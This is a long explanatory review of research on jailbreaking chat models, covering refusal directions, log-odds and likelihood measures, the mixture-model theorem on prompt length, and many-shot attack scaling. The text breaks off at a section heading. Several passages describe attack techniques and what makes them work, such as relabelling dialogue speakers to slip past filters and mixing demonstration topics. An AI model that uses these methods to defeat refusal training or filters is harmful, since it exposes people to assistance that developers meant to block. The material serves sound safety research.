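# How strong prompts override trained refusals in language models: sudden or gradual failure, brittleness, and the measurement of robustness

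## Trained refusals, and what makes a prompt strong

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model (a program that continues text) that a developer has trained further to answer questions and decline harmful requests. It will usually refuse to help with a burglary, for example, but this refusal is a learned tendency that some prompts overcome. A few of these prompts are as long as a short novel, while others add a string of gibberish to an ordinary request or ask the model to play a role. As prompts get stronger, refusals may weaken gradually, which gives testers some warning, or they may hold and then collapse. In the second case, a test that stops just short of the collapse will make the model look safe.

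### How a model produces an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text available to it at a given moment: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and whatever either side has already written. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) describes how the model generates text from this context. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates these lists, one layer at a time. The last layer yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the computation to get the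 next token.

Companies often run separate filters around a model, but nothing inside this loop checks the answer against a rule. The instructions, the question and the half-written answer are all in the same context, and they affect what follows only through the probabilities of the next token. Much therefore depends on how an answer starts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, observed that each chat model tends to open its refusals with one of a few stock phrases, so the probabilities of the first token give a fair estimate of whether the model will refuse.

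### What refusal training changes

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, some of which describes fraud, weapons and similar subjects. The developer later trains the model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. This may consist of harmful requests paired with refusals, or the developer may use reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of answer the developer wants. Afterwards, a harmful request makes the opening words of a refusal very likely and those of a harmful answer very unlikely, though still possible, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

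OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes an approach, introduced with GPT-5, that trains models to give the most helpful answer within safety limits rather than simply to comply or refuse. For example, a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework could come from a hobbyist or a bomb-maker, so the model can give a general answer without the risky detail. Most experiments on strong prompts still classify answers as either complying or refusing, so they miss some of the variation between the two.

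The main evidence that refusal training leaves the underlying ability in place is that the training is easy to undo. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, a small early model, to prefer non-toxic text over toxic text. They found that the training had bypassed the toxic capabilities without removing them, and a simple intervention brought the toxic behaviour back. For a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, the defence paper *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that 72 to 79 percent of attacks succeeded after fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model most of what it then writes, so the model presumably had the knowledge already. Some developers try to remove the knowledge itself by filtering the pre-training data.

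Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary material such as general instructions, programming tasks and school mathematics. Harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 resulting versions. To test whether these versions still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the altered ones. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly in all 138, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests.

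The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer begins. There, the probe's separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size where refusals had weakened, compared with 87 percent where they had held. The link between detecting harm and declining to help seems to have failed. Cao and colleagues caution that a probe shows what information a model's states contain, which the model may not use. They also tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and outsiders cannot run the same test on closed models because they cannot see the internals.

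### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request that its training taught it to refuse. The kinds that matter most here work by quite different means:

- Prompts with many demonstrations contain invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker cares about.
- Optimised strings are runs of characters, usually meaningless to a human reader, that a search program has adjusted until the model becomes likelier to comply.
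- Assigned roles give the model a character to play, one whose answers would differ from those of a careful assistant.
- Long conversations approach the harmful request over many turns instead of stating it at the outset.
- Long input or reasoning puts a great deal of other text, from the user or from the model's own working, between the start of the exchange and the answer.

Several of these became practical only when models could take in more text. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) gives the input limit as about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay, and a million or more for some models by April 2024. The company's researchers used the longer inputs for prompts with up to 256 demonstrations.

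### Measuring prompt strength

A prompt is strong to the extent that it moves a model from refusing towards complying. Let *p* be the probability that the model complies with some harmful request, and suppose for simplicity that it otherwise refuses. The odds of complying are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds *x* are the natural logarithm of those odds:

*x* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is the same as *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

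At zero, the model is equally likely to comply or refuse, and below zero it is more likely to refuse. The second formula describes the logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

| Log-odds of complying | Probability of complying | Rise from the row above | Negative log-likelihood of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | | 4.02 |
| −2 | 12% | 10 points | 2.13 |
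| 0 | 50% | 38 points | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 points | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 10 points | 0.02 |

The log-odds rise by the same amount with each row, but the probability rises by 10 percentage points, then 38, then 38, then 10. The slope of the curve at any point is *p*(1 − *p*), so a small increase in log-odds adds about fourteen times as much probability at the midpoint as it does at −4. A prompt that takes a model from −10 to −8 raises the log-odds as much as one that takes it from −2 to 0, but it raises the probability of complying only from about 0.005 percent to 0.03 percent, a change nobody using the model would notice.

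Most papers report a coarser measure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Arditi and colleagues, for example, gave their models 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and used a separate classifier to judge each answer. Researchers dispute how to judge answers, and the ASR also has limited resolution. With one answer per request, the rate on 159 requests cannot change by less than about 0.6 percentage points. If a prompt raises the chance of compliance from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the ASR will most likely be zero both before and after.

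Negative log-likelihood (the last column of the table) picks up such changes. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer, so lower means likelier:

NLL = −ln P(answer | context).

A researcher can calculate the probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, without waiting for the model to produce that answer by chance. Suppose the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer falls from 12 to 8. The answer becomes 55 times more likely, rising from about 6 in a million to 3 in 10,000, but a hundred sampled answers would very probably show no difference. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues), the research paper behind Anthropic's account, uses log-probabilities for this reason in its study of how attacks scale with prompt length. In the table, negative log-likelihood drops most between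 −4 and −2, where the probability has barely begun to climb.

The drawback is that, in practice, this measure refers to one exact wording. The table treats "complying" as a single outcome, but a real harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens and have countless paraphrases. In some of Anil and colleagues' tests, the measure is around 100 for insulting replies and above 500 for deceptive ones. Taken literally, a value of 500 means that exact text is all but impossible, though the model might well comply in other words. The level is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack works, but its change as the prompt grows is informative.

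### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues also looked for what produces a refusal inside the model, in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. At each token of a request, a model computes activations, a list of thousands of numbers that can be treated as the coordinates of a point. They averaged these points over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages. They repeated this at several layers and token positions, and for each model kept the difference that best controlled refusal, called the refusal direction.

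Removing this direction from the activations made the models stop refusing most of a set of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model would not list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 79.9 before, although it lost 2.3 points on TruthfulQA, which asks about misinformation and stereotypes. That refusal can be removed with so little effect on other abilities is further evidence that it suppresses abilities without erasing them.

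In the same experiments, Arditi and colleagues scored refusal by the log-odds that the first token opens a refusal, because this scale separates probabilities that are all close to zero or one. With the direction removed, the average score on harmful requests was about −4.2 for Qwen 72B, which corresponds to a refusal probability of roughly 1.4 percent, and −14.4 for Gemma 2B, which corresponds to about one in two million. A count of refusals would barely distinguish the two models, but a prompt or defence meant to restore refusal would have to raise the log-odds much more in Gemma.

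Prompts can also suppress the refusal direction without any edit to the model. In Qwen 1.8B, adding one optimised string to harmful requests lowered activity along the direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the added string. This result comes from one string in one small model, and Arditi and colleagues do not offer it as a general account of jailbreaks. They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal or a related concept such as danger.

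Later work has revised the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the main revisions, both from 2025: Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Jailbreaks seem to differ in which of these two signals they suppress. *HARC* (2026) compared three attacks and found that a role-play prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, an automated rewriting method did roughly the reverse, and disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. Kumar and Ahuja look for a separate explanation of each successful jailbreak. In a Llama model, they could restore the refusal with an average of about six small internal changes, chosen separately for each prompt.

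A single scale of strength still seems a reasonable approximation for whether a model refuses at all. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were merely incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed clearly, and removing the one for safety left many of the refusals unrelated to safety in place. But pushing the model along any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused.

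### At a point, or by degrees?

Inside the model, much of this looks gradual. Joad and colleagues got more refusals the harder they pushed, and in Cao and colleagues' altered models, larger increases in harmful compliance went with larger drops in the harmfulness signal just before the answer (rank correlation −0.87). But a user sees a single answer, which either helps or does not. Under greedy decoding, a narrow lead of one opening token over another can determine which.

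Suppose that each page added to a prompt raises the log-odds of complying by the same amount. Plotted against length, the log-odds then form a straight line, while the probability stays flat for a long while, climbs steeply, and flattens again. Under greedy decoding, the model may refuse a single request at every length up to some page and comply from there on. A researcher could call the same behavior gradual or sudden, depending on which of these measures the paper reports.

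The log-odds could also jump at a certain prompt length, so the choice of plot may not explain every sudden failure. Whether refusal fails suddenly or gradually therefore depends first on how much each addition to a prompt changes the log-odds, and whether that amount stays steady as the prompt grows.

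## Why a long enough prompt can restore a suppressed behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes conditions under which each sentence added to a prompt can shift the log-odds by at least a fixed amount. If a model meets those conditions, a long enough prompt can restore any behaviour that training has suppressed but not removed, and a short formula gives a sufficient length. The proof is sound, but it applies to models with a particular structure, and there is little evidence that chat models have that structure. Later papers nonetheless cite it as proof that refusal training alone cannot make a model safe.

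The framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some quality, such as politeness. It measures a model's behaviour after a prompt as the average score of the sentences the model might write next. A well-trained model averages close to +1 with no prompt, and the theorems concern how far a prompt can lower that average.

### The premises

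The main premise is that the model is a mixture of an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊. The probability of any piece of text is then

P(text) = *w* P₋(text) + (1 − *w*) P₊(text).

On this view, the model is like a program that picks one of two authors at random, one good and one bad, and has that author write the whole text. The prior weight *w* is the chance that it picks the bad author, which corresponds to the share of the model's unprompted behaviour that comes from its ill-behaved part. Refusal training makes *w* very small. The idea comes from pre-training, where a model learns from many sources that one could sort into a toxic group and a decent one. The ill-behaved part must also stay bad, with an average score below zero whatever text comes before.

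The two parts must also be easy to tell apart. For each new sentence the ill-behaved part generates, we can divide the probability that this part would produce it by the probability that the other part would. The natural logarithm of this ratio must average more than some number β, however long the text already is. (This average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) If β is 5, the ill-behaved part is about 150 times more likely than the other to produce a typical sentence.

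The last premise is that the prompt updates the weights by conditioning, as in Bayes' rule:

odds of the ill-behaved part = *w*/(1 − *w*) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt).

This follows from the first premise. A language model's probability for the next sentence is its probability for the prompt followed by that sentence, divided by its probability for the prompt alone. If the model is a mixture over whole texts, this division reweights the parts of the mixture without the model having to reason about who is writing.

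### How long a prompt is enough

Before any prompt, the log-odds of the ill-behaved part are about −ln(1/*w*). A sequence of *m* sentences from that part adds more than β*m* on average, so at least one such sequence must add that much. Used as the prompt, it leaves the well-behaved part with a weight of at most e^(−β*m*)/*w*. Because scores run from −1 to +1, this remaining weight can lift the model's average score above that of the ill-behaved part by at most twice its own size. Making the difference smaller than some chosen ε gives the first theorem, in which a sufficient number of sentences is

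*m* = (1/β) × (ln(1/*w*) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

The steps above need only ln 2, so the ln 4 leaves a small margin. From their experiments, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/*w*) and 5 to 20 for β. With ln(1/*w*) at 20, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or 4.7, so five sentences are enough. If each sentence adds exactly 5 to the log-odds, the weights change as follows:

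| Sentences in the prompt | Log-odds of the ill-behaved part | Weight of the ill-behaved part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 | −15 | 3 in 10 million |
| 2 | −10 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% |

The two parts have equal weight after ln(1/*w*)/β sentences, which is four here. If one part always complies and the other always refuses, this is also the breaking point, the prompt length at which the model is as likely to comply as to refuse. The answers barely change over the first three sentences, although each sentence shifts the log-odds as much as the fourth does.

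The sufficient length depends on the logarithm of 1/*w* because each sentence multiplies the odds, here by about 150. Training that makes *w* a thousand times smaller therefore adds only 1.4 sentences to that length, and a millionfold reduction adds 2.8. To raise the length from five sentences to fifty with the same β, training would have to reduce *w* to around 10^(−107).

The theorem gives a prompt length that is sufficient to restore the behaviour, but Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that shorter prompts could also work. Because the theorem does not rule out a shorter successful prompt, it does not support their suggestion that limiting prompt length might in theory protect a well-trained model.

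The guarantee still holds if each new sentence adds less evidence than the last, provided that the evidence does not shrink too fast. If the *m*th sentence adds only β/√*m*, the total still grows without limit, and ten sentences are enough in the example above. But if the total levels off below ln(1/*w*), the guarantee no longer holds.

### Protective text and repeated answers

The other three theorems deal with measures that might resist such a prompt. A developer can begin the context with a system prompt in the style of the well-behaved part. This text counts as evidence for that part, so the attacker has to outweigh it. The length of prompt that is enough to restore the behaviour therefore grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt. By the paper's estimates, each sentence of the system prompt adds one and a half to three sentences to that length, plus an allowance for chance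 variation.

The same thing happens in a conversation. A user who opens with a short harmful request gets a refusal, which joins the context and favours the well-behaved part. The user then needs enough text to outweigh the model's replies as well as the original *w*. (By the same logic, a harmful reply would make further harmful replies likelier.)

A developer can also sample several answers and show only the best one. The user then sees a bad answer only if every sample comes from the ill-behaved part. This adds little protection, because the weight of the well-behaved part shrinks exponentially as the prompt grows. Choosing the best of 100 answers adds ln(100)/β to the prompt length sufficient to restore the behaviour, which is less than one sentence when β is 5.

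Some later measurements are consistent with the idea that harmless text in a prompt offsets harmful text. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) put harmful and harmless demonstrations into prompts for seven models that accept images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. In the text version of the attack, four harmful demonstrations alone had success rates of 29 to 52 percent. Adding four harmless demonstrations lowered the rate on all seven models, by 0.6 to 8 percentage points. Adding four more harmful ones raised it by 2.6 to 12 points.

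### The experiment on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they made stand-ins. For the ill-behaved part, they fine-tuned Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had already trained to behave well, on statements expressing a bad trait such as disagreeableness or hostility to immigration. They used the fine-tuned model to generate ten prompts of at least ten sentences each. They then gave these prompts to the original chat model one sentence at a time, drew 32 replies after each sentence, and judged by hand whether the first sentence of each reply was good or bad.

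After one sentence, all the replies were still good. The share of good replies then fell along a reversed S-shaped curve, which in theory should be centred at ln(1/*w*)/β. The researchers estimated that centre separately by measuring how quickly the chat model's predictions approached those of the stand-in. The fitted value was about three sentences, close to where the replies actually turned bad. Adding Llama's default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

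This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because once the chat model predicts the same text as a badly behaved model, it will write bad replies whether or not it is a mixture. The test also concerned unpleasant opinions, and a model that voices them may still refuse to help with a crime.

If the stand-in for the ill-behaved part were really a part of the model, the whole model would give any text at least *w* times the probability that the stand-in gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of the stand-in's probability to the whole model's would then never exceed ln(1/*w*), however long the text is, and neither would the sum of the average differences per sentence. In the Llama experiment, the difference started at the value that the researchers took for ln(1/*w*) and fell roughly in a straight line to almost nothing over about three sentences. Such differences add up to about twice that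 value, so either the true *w* is far smaller than the estimate or the stand-in is not a part of the model. Wolf and colleagues call their fitted values approximations.

The measurement behind the highest value of β, about 20, has a similar problem. It used a different stand-in, trained on bad statements separated by line breaks. The chat model stayed well-behaved when given this stand-in's prompts, and the two models kept differing by about 20 per sentence as the prompts grew. If this stand-in had been part of the chat model, with ln(1/*w*) no higher than 30, the difference would have almost vanished after two sentences.

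The prompts that did change the chat model came from a stand-in trained with markers from Llama's chat format between the statements. Bad content was evidently not enough without the right presentation. The theory could account for this if the two stand-ins resemble different ill-behaved parts with different weights, but it would then no longer predict which prompts will work.

### Are chat models mixtures?

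Any model can be described as a mixture, because one can always split its probabilities into two portions and label one of them bad. The substantive claim is that the bad portion stays bad after every prompt and never becomes hard to distinguish from the good one. Real text may not fit this claim. For example, a villain in a novel may reform, and a news report may quote a threat before returning to neutral prose.

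Wolf and colleagues support the premise by showing that a simple classifier could separate good statements from bad ones using the internal activations of LLaMA models, with an average accuracy of about 95 percent across 100 kinds of behaviour. This shows that the models represent the difference, but the theorem requires them to have two persistent ways of generating text, which is a stronger condition.

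Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier mixture theories lacked direct validation. To test the idea, they recorded the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B as it responded to prompts with various demonstrations, then fitted statistical models with one to four clusters. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra clusters and for which lower is better. Two clusters scored 96,813, against 100,988 for one, 100,323 for three and 104,936 for four. This is better evidence than a classifier trained to find a known distinction would give, because the number of clusters was not fixed in advance. Still, a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies might produce two clusters under almost any theory, so the result does not show that the prompt reweights two fixed parts by Bayes' rule.

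The same experiments suggest that each addition to a prompt may not have a fixed effect. The attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded 26 percent of the time with eight harmful demonstrations from one category of harm, and 42 percent of the time with eight from different categories. Zhang and colleagues account for this by subtracting a term for overlap between demonstrations.

The shifts were also much smaller than the Llama estimates imply. Twelve demonstrations raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 10.8 to 46.9 percent, or about 2.0 in log-odds, whereas β is supposed to be at least 5 for a single sentence. The comparison is rough, because averaging over many requests flattens the curve and these demonstrations did not come from any ill-behaved part. Still, "five sentences" is not a reliable forecast for current models.

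### Can the weight be zero?

The theorem applies even if *w* is small, as long as it is above zero. Softmax gives every token some probability, so every harmful text is possible, but that does not by itself show that *w* is above zero. *Emergence World* (2026), a paper on long-running groups of AI agents, gives a similar reading of the theorem, describing it as proof that a prompt of bounded length can elicit any behaviour that has a positive probability.

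That leaves out the mixture condition, without which the claim is false. A model that writes a bad sentence one time in a billion, independently of everything before it, is a counterexample. Every harmful text has a positive probability, but no prompt makes the next sentence more likely to be bad. The model has no part that stays bad, so its *w*, in the theorem's sense, is zero. Real chat models do respond to context, but we need experiments to find out how strongly.

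There is a good argument that common training methods leave harmful answers possible. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. This keeps the model useful, but it also means that any harmful answer the earlier model could give remains possible. They changed the penalty so that, for harmful requests, it compared the model with its earlier answers to a safer version of the request. The average attack success rate on HarmBench then fell from 42.0 to 37.0 percent. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue more generally that training cannot delete any answers if it only reweights them. Both arguments are about whether particular answers remain possible, so neither establishes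 that the model has a persistent ill-behaved part.

Su and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem that does not need Wolf's main premise, the mixture. They separate the harmful subject of a request from its wording, and assume that an attacker can shift the model's answers a certain distance by changing only the wording. A jailbreak then probably exists if harmful answers sufficiently outnumber safe ones. However, the theorem assumes much of the attacker's power, and it does not give the prompt length needed.

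A developer would also find it hard to show that *w* is zero. If *w* were two in a billion, a tester would need about 500 million unprompted samples to expect one from the ill-behaved part. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that if a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being evaluated, the results of a finite set of tests may fit both a safe model and an unsafe one.

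### Finding the prompt, and filtering it

The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists, but this may be little help in finding one. In an extension, Wolf and colleagues show that most prompts sampled from the ill-behaved part of the model will work if they are long enough. With the values used earlier, ten sentences are enough for nine in ten prompts to work if the evidence varies little from sentence to sentence. At the upper end of the variation they report, the figure is forty. However, nobody can sample from the ill-behaved part of a real model.

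They answer that a stand-in worked well enough for Llama. However, they made it by fine-tuning the same model they were attacking, and anyone who can do that already has a badly behaved model and hardly needs the prompt. For a closed model, an attacker would have to build the stand-in from some other model, which the experiment did not test. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) uses the theory of incompleteness to argue that some true statements about the complexity of adversarial prompts have no proof. This limit on proof does not make attacks easier to find.

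The four theorems describe the model alone, but a separate filter may block the answer even when a prompt restores the ill-behaved part. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering cannot always work. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, one can construct a model for which no filter much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The harmful instruction is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the constructed model may be contrived, so the result leaves open how well filters work on the models people actually use.

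Dutt and colleagues tested filters on existing models and found that harmful outputs became rarer as they allowed the filters more queries, but the rate levelled off above zero. They identified harmful outputs by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs could be harmless text that contained those keywords.

### Does refusal training shorten the prompt?

Wolf and colleagues repeated their experiment on the version of Llama 2 13B that Meta had not trained to behave well. It began giving bad replies after a single sentence, but the change was smoother than in the chat model, and the estimated β was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value. They conjecture that refusal training lowers *w*, which makes bad behaviour rarer, but raises β, which makes it easier to pick out with a prompt.

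These two effects change the sufficient length in opposite directions. Suppose training reduced the weight *w* from e^(−5) to e^(−20), a factor of about three million, but raised β from 1 to 5. The sufficient length would fall from nine sentences to five.

In the opinion article *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) build a broader argument on this conjecture. They argue that a model needs a clear distinction between good and bad to behave well, and that the clearer the distinction, the easier it is for an attacker to reverse. Their plainest example is editing a model's activations, and the refusal direction suggests that they have a point there. For prompts, they cite Wolf's work as both theoretical and empirical evidence. The theory allows β to rise but doesn't explain why it should. The empirical comparison is flawed because the statements were separated by line breaks in the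 untrained model's prompts but by chat-format markers in the chat model's, so some of the fivefold difference may come from the formatting.

The newer results are mixed. In the text attack by Zhang and colleagues, twelve demonstrations raised the log-odds of success by about 2.0 on GPT-5.4, which had the lowest starting success rate. The increase was about 1.5 on Qwen3-VL-2B, which had the highest, as its rate rose from 37.0 to 71.6 percent. That fits the conjecture, although the attack still succeeded much less often on GPT-5.4. But Gemini 3.5 also started low, at 19.3 percent, and its log-odds rose by only about 1.5. These models differ in size and many other ways besides their refusal training, so a proper test would give identical prompts to one model before and after that training.

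## Many-shot prompts: how each added example makes harmful answers likelier

Anil and colleagues studied many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with harmful demonstrations. They had access to Anthropic's own models at successive stages of training, so they could compare the attack's effect across those stages. Harmful answers became likelier along a regular curve as demonstrations were added. Refusal training changed how likely harmful answers were at the start, but hardly changed how quickly added demonstrations raised that likelihood. Later work has found ways to flatten the curve in small models, as well as simple additions to the prompt that make the attack less effective.

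### The 2024 experiments

A model with no refusal training wrote the demonstrations. The researchers shuffled them, formatted them and the final question as a dialogue between a user and the target model, and sent it all to the target model as a single message. The plain version of the attack requires API access, because chat products such as ChatGPT do not let users insert an invented conversation history.

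"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested whether models would help with harmful requests, answer yes-or-no questions as a malevolent personality would, and insult users who had asked something harmless. On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with five demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour in the prompt, but worked consistently with 256. The model adopted the malevolent and insulting behaviour almost completely. For harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

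The team also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the personality questions, and about 128 demonstrations were enough to make every model adopt the harmful behaviour. A separate group within the team then wrote its own code and repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with the HarmBench requests. Many-shot prompts succeeded more often than the other techniques in HarmBench, sometimes by a wide margin.

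### The power law

Besides success rates, Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful answers, averaged over many questions. With *n* demonstrations, it followed a power law:

expected negative log-likelihood = *C n*^(−*a*) + *K*.

*K* is the floor that the curve approaches as *n* grows. *C*, the intercept, is the curve's height above that floor at one demonstration. Anil and colleagues treat *C* as a measure of how the model behaves with no demonstrations, although the formula has no finite value at *n* = 0. The exponent *a* sets how fast the curve falls. Halving the distance to the floor takes four times as many demonstrations if *a* is 0.5, and sixteen times as many if *a* is 0.25.

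Each added demonstration therefore has less effect than the one before. Going from one to four demonstrations has the same proportional effect as going from 64 to 256. In the simplest version of Wolf and colleagues' theory, by contrast, every sentence adds the same amount to the log-odds.

A positive floor, *K*, does not by itself show that the model is still resisting. The floor can be close to zero for a yes-or-no question, because a fully compliant model would give the harmful answer nearly every time, but for one exact wording of a long answer it stays well above zero even if the model never refuses. Converting a fall in this measure into a success rate requires further assumptions.

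The same formula fitted harmless tasks, including logic problems, trivia and commonsense questions. Anil and colleagues suggest that many-shot jailbreaking works through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. If so, developers may find it hard to block the attack without making the model worse at learning from ordinary examples.

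The shared formula is only modest evidence for a shared mechanism. The researchers analysed a simplified model built around induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. Two different mechanisms in this model produced power laws, so the shape of the curve cannot show which one is responsible.

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added demonstrations to prompts for two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They plotted the activations at the last token of a fixed harmful question on a map that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The points seemed to move gradually as the number of demonstrations grew. They lay in the harmful region with one demonstration, between the two regions with two, four and eight, in that order, and in the harmless region with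 16.

Chen and colleagues argue that activations shift because demonstrations act approximately like fine-tuning on the same examples. However, their formula for the shift averages over the demonstrations instead of adding them up, so as written it gives the direction of the shift but does not explain why more demonstrations make it larger.

### Model size, format and topic

Across five model sizes in the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents, and so needed fewer demonstrations to elicit harmful answers. This fits the in-context learning explanation, since larger models are often better at learning from examples. A safety test on a small model may therefore underestimate the risk in a larger one.

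Anil and colleagues changed the prompt format by relabelling the speakers in the dialogue in several ways, which shifted the intercept but barely affected the exponent. The attack seemed to become somewhat more effective, possibly because the altered prompts looked less like anything in the refusal training. As demonstrations accumulated, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels came to resemble those of the standard ones. A filter that checks only for the standard labels would therefore miss a version of the attack that works at least as well.

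The choice of topics had a larger effect. When the final question was a request for help with deception, demonstrations only about discrimination failed, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations about deception. An attacker may therefore not need examples of the particular harm they want help with, if the examples are varied enough.

Most later evidence also suggests that many-shot attacks succeed more often when the demonstrations cover varied topics. Zhang and colleagues found a higher success rate for mixed categories on GPT-5.4, and *PANDAS* (2025), a paper on long-context attacks, supports the same conclusion. However, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found no consistent advantage for mixed topics in Llama and Qwen models. They suggest that the difference may arise because they used public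 datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues used freshly generated demonstrations.

### Refusal training moves the start of the curve

Anil and colleagues tracked how the power law changed as Claude models went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, which made a harmful answer less likely at any given number of demonstrations. Neither lowered the exponent or significantly changed the floor *K*.

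The researchers then trained models on the attack itself. For supervised learning, they trained the model on harmless responses to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, then tested it with up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they gave a smaller Claude model similar prompts and penalized harmful answers. Both methods again raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged.

This postpones failure but doesn't prevent it. Suppose, for example, that *K* is zero and that an attack becomes useful once the negative log-likelihood falls to 1. The attack then needs *C*^(1/*a*) demonstrations.

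| Effect of training | *C* | *a* | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Intercept doubles | 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Intercept quadruples | 32 | 0.5 | 1,024 |
| Exponent halves | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |
| Exponent falls to zero | 8 | 0 | No number is enough |

At 250 tokens each, 1,024 demonstrations would fill about a quarter of a one-million-token context. Quadrupling the intercept would therefore protect a model with a short context but not a long one. Halving the exponent does more than quadrupling the intercept. Only an exponent of zero, or a floor above the level the attacker needs, would stop the attack at every length.

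Still, a higher intercept is useful. In this example, doubling it quadruples the length of prompt an attacker needs, and the increase would be greater with a smaller exponent. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough to protect models with a limited context, but they worry that an attacker can lower the intercept by combining methods. Adding another known jailbreak to the demonstrations raised the success rate at every prompt length they tried. Adding an optimised string helped a great deal when the prompt had no demonstrations, but much less in longer prompts.

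The result also bears on Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that refusal training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt. With *a* at 0.5, going from one demonstration to four removes half of *C*, which is a drop of 4 if *C* is 8 and a drop of 8 if *C* is 16. A model with a higher *C* and the same *a* therefore shifts further with each demonstration, as the conjecture predicts. But it still needs more demonstrations to reach any given level, so on this evidence refusal training makes many-shot attacks longer.

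### Can training flatten the curve?

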